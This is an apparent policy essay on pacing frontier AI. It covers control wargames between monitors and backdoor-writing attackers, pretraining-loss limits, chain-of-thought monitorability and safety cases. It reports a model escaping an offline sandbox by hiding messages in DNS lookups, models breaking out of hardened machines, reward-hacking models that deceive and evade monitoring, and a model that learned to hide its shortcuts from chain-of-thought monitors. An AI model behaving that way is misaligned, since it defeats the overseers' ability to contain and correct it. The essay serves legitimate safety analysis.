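The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, the Guard's 10% success rate means odds of nine to one against it, so the formula gives H − G = 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382. A general lead of 400 points therefore gave the attacker about the same advantage as a 382-point lead in a single round of the game.

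The slopes of the two lines matter as much as the gap between them. In Backdoor Code, the Guards' line starts higher but the Houdinis' line is steeper. As an invented example, suppose the Guard starts 100 points ahead, and each new generation of models adds 20 points to Guards and 70 to Houdinis. The Guard's chance of winning falls from 64% to 50% after two generations and to 36% after four, even though the two always have the same general ability. Upgrading the monitor whenever the agents improve may therefore not be enough to keep oversight from weakening.

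The success rates in the table assume that developers can use nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each contest easier but add contests, and the Guard has to win them all. In a game where Guards have a 400-point advantage over equally able Houdinis and both improve at the same rate, a single step to a model 400 points stronger in general ability succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points raise this to 58%, but four steps of 100 lower it to 52%. Smaller steps help only up to a point, and they don't help at all in a game that favours neither side.

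Engels and colleagues also considered what happens if developers repeat the process and a single failure means permanent loss of control. If each round has a 1% chance of failure and rounds come every three months, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about 17 years. If progress doubles in speed, so that rounds come every six weeks, this takes less than nine years.

These percentages are not estimates of the chance of controlling a real model. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and a model that was really trying to escape might behave differently. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human, and another language model judged who had won the wargames. More capable Houdinis were better at writing backdoors that worked, but not at disguising them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and real overseers also have sandboxes, logs and the power to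 switch systems off.

The games put the two sides of the rule on a common scale, at least for one task at a time. In each generation, a company could have its newest model attack its current monitor in realistic tests and see whether the attacker's rating was rising faster than the monitor's.

### A rule that today's numbers could support

As of early December 2026, nobody could use these numbers to check whether capability was growing faster than oversight overall, because METR has a rough estimate for capability growth but there is no comparable figure for oversight. A cap on capability growth alone would also be hard to enforce. If the limit were 1.5 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would be over it by METR's main estimate, while the industry would be under it by the estimate for all developers. The evidence also arrives slowly. METR published a week after its visit ended, but by then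 the acceleration had been under way for about a year.

A company could feasibly adopt a more modest rule. It would commit to full monitoring coverage of its internal agents, and would give a new model no wider access than the last one until outside testers found that monitors catch at least as large a share of the new model's planted bad actions as they did of the last model's. This rule needs no common unit for capability and oversight, and the tests would show directly whether oversight was getting worse. Measuring the catch rate precisely would take many planted actions. If monitors catch 89 of 100, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 83% to 95%, while the same catch rate on 1,000 would narrow the range to about 87% to 91%.

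The testers would have to keep changing the attacks, since a company could otherwise tune its monitors to the ones it had already seen. Results are also less trustworthy when models detect signs that they are being tested. The testers would also need the right to finish, because a company that can cancel a test of its monitors halfway through can avoid a bad result. Anthropic could cancel METR's check of its computing power in this way.

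## Shared capability limits based on pretraining loss

In 2023 OpenAI suggested that companies agree on a yearly rate of capability growth, but it had no scale to measure it. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Companies would agree on limits in terms of this measure and cross each one only after people had become better at understanding and monitoring models.

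Pachocki argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. He therefore expects better prediction to bring new abilities, including some that nobody is testing for yet.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Its cross-entropy loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

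L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. Perplexity is e^L, which is why people also call the loss log-perplexity.

Suppose two models read the three tokens "the cat sat".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to "the" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to "cat" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
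| Probability given to "sat" | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Loss | (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) / 3 = 1.386 | (0.693 + 0.693 + 0.693) / 3 = 0.693 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |

On average, model A's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens, and model B's were as uncertain as a coin toss. The probabilities also determine how much the text can be compressed, because a token with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to store. The text takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits with model A and 3 bits with model B.

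Pretraining loss is a model's loss on text it hasn't seen before, after pretraining but before reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

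Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss happened in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, this range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, like model B's. A company with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months at the 2026 rate, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

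The sharp bend in the trend may not be entirely real. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admitted the test set was small. For example, if a company added more code like its own to the training data, its loss would fall faster on this test than on other text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend. OpenAI could help settle the question by measuring the same models on several other kinds of text.

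### The common limits

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would commit to staying within a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, after which a new limit and a new milestone would apply. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

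Companies would raise the shared limit in steps as oversight improves. Capability could grow at any speed between one limit and the next. If the limits were far apart, evaluators might have to deal with a very large advance all at once, so the distance between limits matters about as much as where the first one is set.

Unlike the computing-power cap that OpenAI floated in 2023, a limit on loss would register gains from better pretraining algorithms, because those gains lower loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also observes that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

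Pachocki himself named four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- It is hard to compare companies.
- Loss has little connection to tests that people can act on. A loss of 0.69 doesn't tell an evaluator whether a model can break into a bank.
- Loss misses progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go.

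The first problem, which is mostly technical, is that loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. In the example above, model B's total loss on the text is 3 × 0.693 = 2.079. If another model gave the whole text the same probability but split it into four tokens, its loss per token would be 2.079 / 4 = 0.52, so it would look much closer to the limit without being any better at prediction.

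Dividing by the number of characters would remove this distortion, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that adjusting for it wasn't hard. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the companies. But Davidmanheim worried that if a naive rule put one company at a disadvantage, that company would have to argue for changing it, and said good-faith proposals shouldn't put a company in that position.

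Not knowing the floor makes it harder to decide where to set a limit. Some text is unpredictable, such as a random password in code, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the loss that a better model could avoid if the floor is 0.60, but less than a quarter if the floor is 0.40, so the same step could be a huge advance or a modest one. Even if researchers knew the floor, they would still have to learn which abilities appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth predicted this for the models OpenAI has already built.

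### Limits relative to people

Sam Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that keeping people in control was both the reason to build AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

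Downes (2026) quotes two proposed principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

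Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But perplexity doesn't compare models with people, so a limit relative to human ability would need a second measure. Setting that limit would also require deciding whose ability counts. If people working with AI count, each new model makes people more capable and so raises the limit on the next one.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal gave no number for the first limit, didn't say who would check compliance, and named no penalty for breaking the rules. Downes, a Canadian researcher and blogger, thought the whole article was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right about the text as it stands, since no company could violate it. But Pachocki did give a range of losses where he expected trouble, and he published data that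 a company would normally keep from its competitors. A company that wanted to avoid limits would have little reason to do this.

### Kaplan's reply

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own losses or explain why they were a poor metric. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, did both on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called Pachocki's post a valuable contribution and shared Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

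Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to the size of the model they plan to build. This would be useful for a limit, because a company could see before starting a training run that it was likely to exceed the limit, whereas capability tests can only show this afterwards.

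As the basis for a limit, however, Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks.

**It misses reinforcement learning.** To show this, Kaplan compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Such an index uses item response theory, a statistical method that puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, explains. In a common version, a model with capability C is expected to score

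1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If D is 137 and a is 0.1, a model with capability 127 would score 27% and one with capability 149 would score 77%. Researchers estimate all these values together from many results, so every model doesn't have to take every test.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples:

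| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while pretraining loss hardly changed. At their pace before October 2025, Anthropic's models took almost a year and a half to gain that much. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

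Anyone watching only OpenAI's pretraining loss would also have missed an acceleration in AI capabilities. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning appeared. But Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had about the same loss.

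In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss fell seven times as fast as before, while METR estimated from index scores that progress across all developers had sped up by a factor of only about 1.4. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, since neither scale has natural units and the periods differ slightly. Still, a company that could choose which measure to report could usually find a reassuring one. A limit should therefore apply as soon as either measure reaches its threshold, even though this would sometimes stop a company unnecessarily.

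Pachocki could reply that he had asked for "other measurements" too. He could also argue that reinforcement learning can improve a given base model only up to a point, so a limit on loss would eventually hold back overall capability. In the table, the first step from GPT-4o added 15.5 points and the next added 6.5, but two steps are too few to establish a slowdown. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further post-training alone to turn one into an AI researcher better than any human. That AI could then build smarter systems without breaking the limit.

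**A loss limit can be gamed.** Kaplan notes that a company can shift its loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Companies normally want their loss to be as low as possible, but a limit would give them a reason to make it look higher. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z.

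A subtler version would target a single token. Suppose that token makes up 1% of the test, and a company trains its model to give it a probability about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times too low. The loss on that token rises by 10, so the average loss rises by 0.10. This would raise a model's loss from 0.70 to 0.80, more than undoing the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but users would notice very little difference.

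Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or retrain the model briefly to see whether its loss drops. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors would catch the worst cases, but that some cases would be ambiguous, such as a company switching to a different training objective. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures. It does seem harder to game than capability indices, at least, because a company can lower its benchmark scores simply by testing its model with poor tools or instructions.

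**The limit pushes developers towards reinforcement learning.** A company that can't improve its pretraining will put the spare resources into reinforcement learning instead. If it had been spending 60% of its training compute on pretraining and 40% on reinforcement learning, moving all of it to reinforcement learning would give that stage 2.5 times as much compute as before. Kaplan worries that this would be the more dangerous way to make progress.

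Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, including results it gets by cheating. In research Anthropic published in November 2025, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring (极客慢生活, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, 2026). A limit on loss might therefore slow capability growth but make the models companies do build harder to trust. To avoid this, the limit would have to cover reinforcement learning as well.

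Lorica points to another problem in Kaplan's reply, which is that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. If a limit held for six months and research continued at the 2026 rate, companies could cut their loss by 0.078 in one step when they lifted it. Somebody might also steal or leak the unused methods in the meantime, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up with the old trend very quickly.

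Larsen and colleagues accept this but still favour a limit on loss. The delay gives people extra time, and the later jump makes things worse overall only if it does more harm than the extra time does good. Companies could also lift the limit gradually. But they would like the proposal much better if it also restrained research on pretraining algorithms, and they think other ways of slowing down would work better (a later section covers some of these).

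### The measures Kaplan prefers

Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these measures with OpenAI and others.

Testing overall capability after all training is finished would have detected o3's advance. Tracking the speed of AI research would give warning of recursive self-improvement, which Kaplan wants to avoid unless humans oversee it. A model's ability to evade monitoring depends on the monitors as well as the model, so it reflects both sides of the rule. If a new model evades the current monitors more often than the previous model did, oversight has fallen behind, regardless of the new model's pretraining loss.

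These measures also have problems. METR's estimates for Anthropic's acceleration covered a wide range, and a model might hide its ability to evade monitoring when it recognises a test. Loss would therefore still be useful as one measure among several. Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan proposes to rely on a single number, and they disagree mainly about how much weight to give to loss.

### What would count as enough understanding

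Most of the debate was about how to measure capability. But a company that reached a limit would also need to know when it could go past it, which depends on the milestone for understanding and monitoring.

The most demanding milestone would be a full account of how a model works. On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, said it had moved away from this goal over the past year. It now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues. If two of the leading teams no longer make full understanding their main goal, a limit that required it could last for decades, and companies would be unlikely to agree to such a limit.

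Pachocki's example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, is much closer. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity and translate it into text. Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. So whether anyone has developed a successor depends on the definition. If a working version is enough, Anthropic could announce that it had reached the milestone before companies had agreed on a limit. If the successor has to be at least as reliable as today's chain-of-thought monitors, someone must first measure how reliable those are.

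OpenAI has developed tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. In one kind, researchers change something in the task and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the model's answer. Others check whether the monitor can work out how the model reached its answer or detect a hidden property of that answer. OpenAI found that monitoring works better when models reason at greater length. Watching only a model's actions and final answers works far worse than reading its reasoning, so losing access to that reasoning would be a serious setback.

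This has begun to happen. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Pachocki expects monitorability to decline further around his 0.68 to 0.70 range, and models to recognise tests more often. If the first threshold depends on whether people can still monitor models, as Altman and Brockman want, it may be close.

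Developers can also damage monitorability by accident. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google unintentionally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning that was for taking shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a fuller account of the run, which was small and wasn't part of any production model. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solutions with features typical of cheating became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

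If those features are a fair guide to how often the model really took shortcuts, the figures work out as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Frequency of cheating-related words | 100 | 39 |

The model was probably taking more shortcuts than before, and about four times as many of them silently, even though a count of the words would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, but it comes from one small training run, and the features are only an indirect sign of cheating.

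A milestone such as "models admit to half as many shortcuts as before" would therefore be harmful, because a company could reach it, even unintentionally, by teaching its models not to mention their shortcuts. The test should measure how many shortcuts the monitor catches out of those that researchers have identified independently, for instance by inspecting the model's code. It should separately count the shortcuts that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning, since companies will need a successor to chain-of-thought monitors to catch those. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gave this run as an example of why. A shared standard could require the same of every company.

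The same problem could arise with monitors that read a model's internal activity. If developers train models until those monitors stop flagging problems, the models may learn to process information in ways the monitors can't detect. Companies would have to keep at least some monitors out of training and use them only for checking.

New tests can also show that an earlier assessment was too generous. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which nobody knew when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. An agreement on common limits would need to let evaluators withdraw approval for a model after it had passed.

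In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that any milestone would work at present because, he wrote, researchers don't know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume and are unlikely to find out soon. If he is right, an honest judge would keep companies at the first limit for a long time. Larsen and colleagues wouldn't mind much, because they think alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. But a company waiting at the limit would have strong commercial reasons to decide that it had reached the milestone, just as Karnofsky felt pressure at Anthropic to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Larsen and colleagues therefore want a reasonable third party to judge, but Pachocki didn't name one.

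## Requiring a safety case before each step: OpenAI in 2026

In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before each new level of capability. By then OpenAI had stopped training twice because its safeguards had fallen behind. It announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The second lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

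| | Pause announced in August | Pause in September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that an upcoming model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities | A research model got out of a sandbox that was supposed to be offline |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and running them with tools |
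| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests | ChatGPT and the public service for developers |
| Before restarting | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Proof that the fixes worked, and more attacks on the sandbox by testers |

### The August pause

Immediately after the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then decided whether each kind of work could resume, starting with safety and alignment research.

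On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy committed the company to pause development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

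OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

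This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, so a competitor that skipped it could do the same work with about a sixth less.

After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after deciding that it might be critical. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, still thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic had argued a few days earlier that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to its 186-page risk report (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

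### Pachocki's warning

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* why he thought no lab could responsibly keep scaling at top speed for much longer. He thought Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but doubted that alignment would stay far enough ahead of general capability.

Pachocki described weaknesses in both of the main ways to train a model to behave well. Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but the behaviour may not carry over to situations that training didn't cover. The agents in July, for example, refrained from manipulating people but broke into computer systems. Alternatively, developers can build on the good behaviour a model picked up from its pretraining data, but if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its principles to reach them.

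Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in new situations, and Pachocki thinks one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore depend on watching what models do. OpenAI's main method, monitoring models' chains of thought, was becoming less reliable, partly because models had started mixing their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers often have to supervise those messages.

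Pachocki concluded that confidence in safety has to constrain scaling. He wanted the companies' voluntary policies to become widely mandated "safety bars" that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He may well have meant it, but New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed out that Pachocki's employer, OpenAI, had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

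### The escape of 20 September

Two weeks later, a research model in an offline sandbox was trying to answer a research question. It failed to reach a search engine directly, but found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. A program can hide short messages in DNS lookups, and the model did this to contact an outside chatbot.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)). If the August rules covered this kind of alert, staff took five times as long as they were allowed.

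Detection had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI took days to find out what its agents were doing, but OpenAI failed to stop the escape once it knew about it. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the model escaped even though its training already penalised such behaviour. OpenAI abandoned the run and planned a new one with more alignment training. It rated the escape as less severe than earlier incidents and said that further pauses were possible. Anthropic had also frozen some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training after its own models escaped.

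Before resuming, OpenAI rebuilt its training environment without live internet access and had its strongest models attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported on 23 October that the models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. It is reassuring that OpenAI found these flaws itself, but they also show that nobody could have known much about how strong the sandbox was before such tests.

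OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). The 35 seconds don't include the time to notice a problem. With September's alert times, the escape would have lasted up to about 19 minutes if the person had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and nearly all of that time would have passed before anyone had looked at the escape.

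### What a safety case contains

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* had already proposed them for AI in 2024, arguing that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

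A case for a training run like September's might look as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In a run of one million tasks, we expect fewer than one escape from the sandbox to last longer than 20 minutes |
| Evidence | In tests, agents tried to escape in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and 1 in 100 attempts succeeded; in drills, monitoring and shutdown ended 95% of escapes within 20 minutes |
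| Argument | There will be about 1,000 attempts and 10 escapes, of which 5%, or 0.5, will last too long |
| Conditions that would defeat it | The shutdown fails; models behave better in tests than in training; agents tell each other how to get out |

If the automatic shutdown doesn't work and people are slow to step in, all 10 escapes could last too long, instead of 0.5. If models recognise the tests and try to escape ten times as often in real training, the number that last too long rises from 0.5 to 5. And if agents can communicate, as they did in July, they could all use a way out that one of them finds. All 1,000 attempts might then succeed, and 50 of the escapes would last too long even with a working shutdown.

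Any one of these conditions would make the claim false even if the arithmetic is correct. The argument depends on the unstated assumptions that the layers of protection work independently and that tests resemble real training. A good safety case makes such assumptions explicit and includes evidence for them. The developer could gather this evidence by, for example, triggering the shutdown without warning during real runs, or planting a message in one sandbox and checking whether agents in others can read it.

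### Who can say no

The September guidelines set out how OpenAI would review a safety case, as 卜 recounts in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the team in charge of a run writes its case, another staff member writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is also accountable for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews.

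If someone later discovers a flaw that may invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should immediately start a plan for pausing every affected run. Runs should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This automatic pause wouldn't have helped on 20 September, because a person did acknowledge the alert. The later rule, under which internet contact alone stops the job, would have helped, provided the shutdown worked.

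By 18 November, OpenAI had organised its safeguards into three stages, described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing the model. Before staff can use the model, it has to pass a review. OpenAI also tests its alignment and then monitors it closely. Another review comes before release, when the safeguards also have to deal with misuse by many customers.

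These stages match how the risks change. A research model may not have finished its alignment training, so its safety case has to rest on containment. Once staff use the model for real work, it needs access to real systems, and the case has to rest more on its behaviour and on monitoring. A convincing case at one stage can therefore be worthless at the next. Reviewing models before staff use them also covers internal use, which rules that apply only at release miss.

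The guidelines give vetoes only to OpenAI's own leaders, though auditors and the board's Safety and Security Committee can check the documents. The dissent report also depends on staff feeling free to disagree, so an employee who feared dismissal would be a poor choice to write it. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the way OpenAI handled the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, but acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating.

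### Amodei's fifth principle

OpenAI can change these reviews whenever it likes. The fifth principle in Amodei's November outline for legislation would make something similar compulsory. A company could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

This closely resembles the promise that Anthropic had dropped in February, mainly because of competition from less careful companies. A law would remove that reason, at least within the US, but it wouldn't make test results clearer or security against states quicker to build.

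Without a common scale, nobody can say what counts as a "matching" gain. A safety case avoids this problem because it concerns whether the safeguards are good enough for one particular model. Amodei's first three principles, on risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators, could supply the evidence and the people to check it. But a legislature would still have to decide how convincing a case must be and who could reject it.

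### Westover's objections

Alek Westover (2026) thinks this is the wrong way to slow down at present. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* considers a rule under which a company has to convince outside auditors before it deploys a model. If they aren't convinced, the company has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

#### It acts too late

Westover compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected.

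A safety margin can answer this part of the objection, but only if the company knows how fast capability is growing and roughly where the danger begins. Suppose danger begins at a capability of 100, capability grows by 2 points a month, and it takes three months to get from the first warning to a complete stop. The company then has to start slowing down at 94, or at 88 if progress doubles in speed. Anthropic tried to build in a margin of this kind in 2023 and gave it up a year later, partly because it couldn't confidently predict how large the margin was.

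The objection is also weaker against rules that apply during training. OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning runs, and Amodei's principle covers both training and deployment.

Westover also makes a point about timing that better measurement wouldn't answer. A company that promises to stop once things get dangerous is hard to believe, but one that slows down now, to its own disadvantage, shows that it is serious. If everyone waits for a failed safety case, the pause may come as a surprise and leave too little time for an international agreement. This is a good reason not to rely on safety cases alone to slow development.

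#### It ignores theft

Westover argues that even if a company could reliably predict whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, blocking only the harmful deployments would be a mistake, because somebody could steal the model, or the methods for building it, and use them without safeguards. Stolen methods could be dangerous even if the company never built a dangerous model itself.

A safety case about one model's behaviour would miss this, because OpenAI's sandboxes are meant to contain models, which is a different problem from keeping spies out. But a regulator could require a second case about the company's security, and Amodei's principle does mention security. The flaw therefore comes from drawing the rule too narrowly. Fixing it would make the rule much stricter, because a company with valuable secrets and weak security might have to stop research even if all its models were harmless.

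Westover argues that somebody has to weigh whether a company with poor security should stop today or continue until AI models can help secure its systems, then pause to do that work. A test of whether one deployment is dangerous doesn't address that choice. He doesn't claim that poor security means companies should stop today, since the second option might be better.

#### Nobody can make a convincing case

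Westover says that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Pachocki's essay largely supports this. If there is no theory of how models generalise and monitoring is getting worse, past behaviour is weak evidence of what a more capable model will do.

This objection concerns the present state of science, and better methods could answer it. It is also less damaging than it sounds, because the developer has to prove its case. If the developer can't, honest auditors would refuse permission, and the rule would become a pause until the science improved. Westover worries that such a pause might last too long, delay the benefits of AI and let an adversary build powerful AI first. But he also favours trying for an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, so he can't object much to the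 length of the pause alone.

Safety cases are more promising for narrower claims. Nobody can yet prove that a model has good values, but testers can check whether a shutdown works or whether a sandbox has known vulnerabilities. This supports using safety cases for containment now. The same methods would be much less convincing for a model that thousands of companies have given access to their systems.

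#### Approval becomes a formality

His last main objection is that auditors won't refuse permission in practice, because the cases will be complicated and rest on judgement, and the pressure to carry on will be great. Companies would then continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, because it is hard to write down what a good case looks like.

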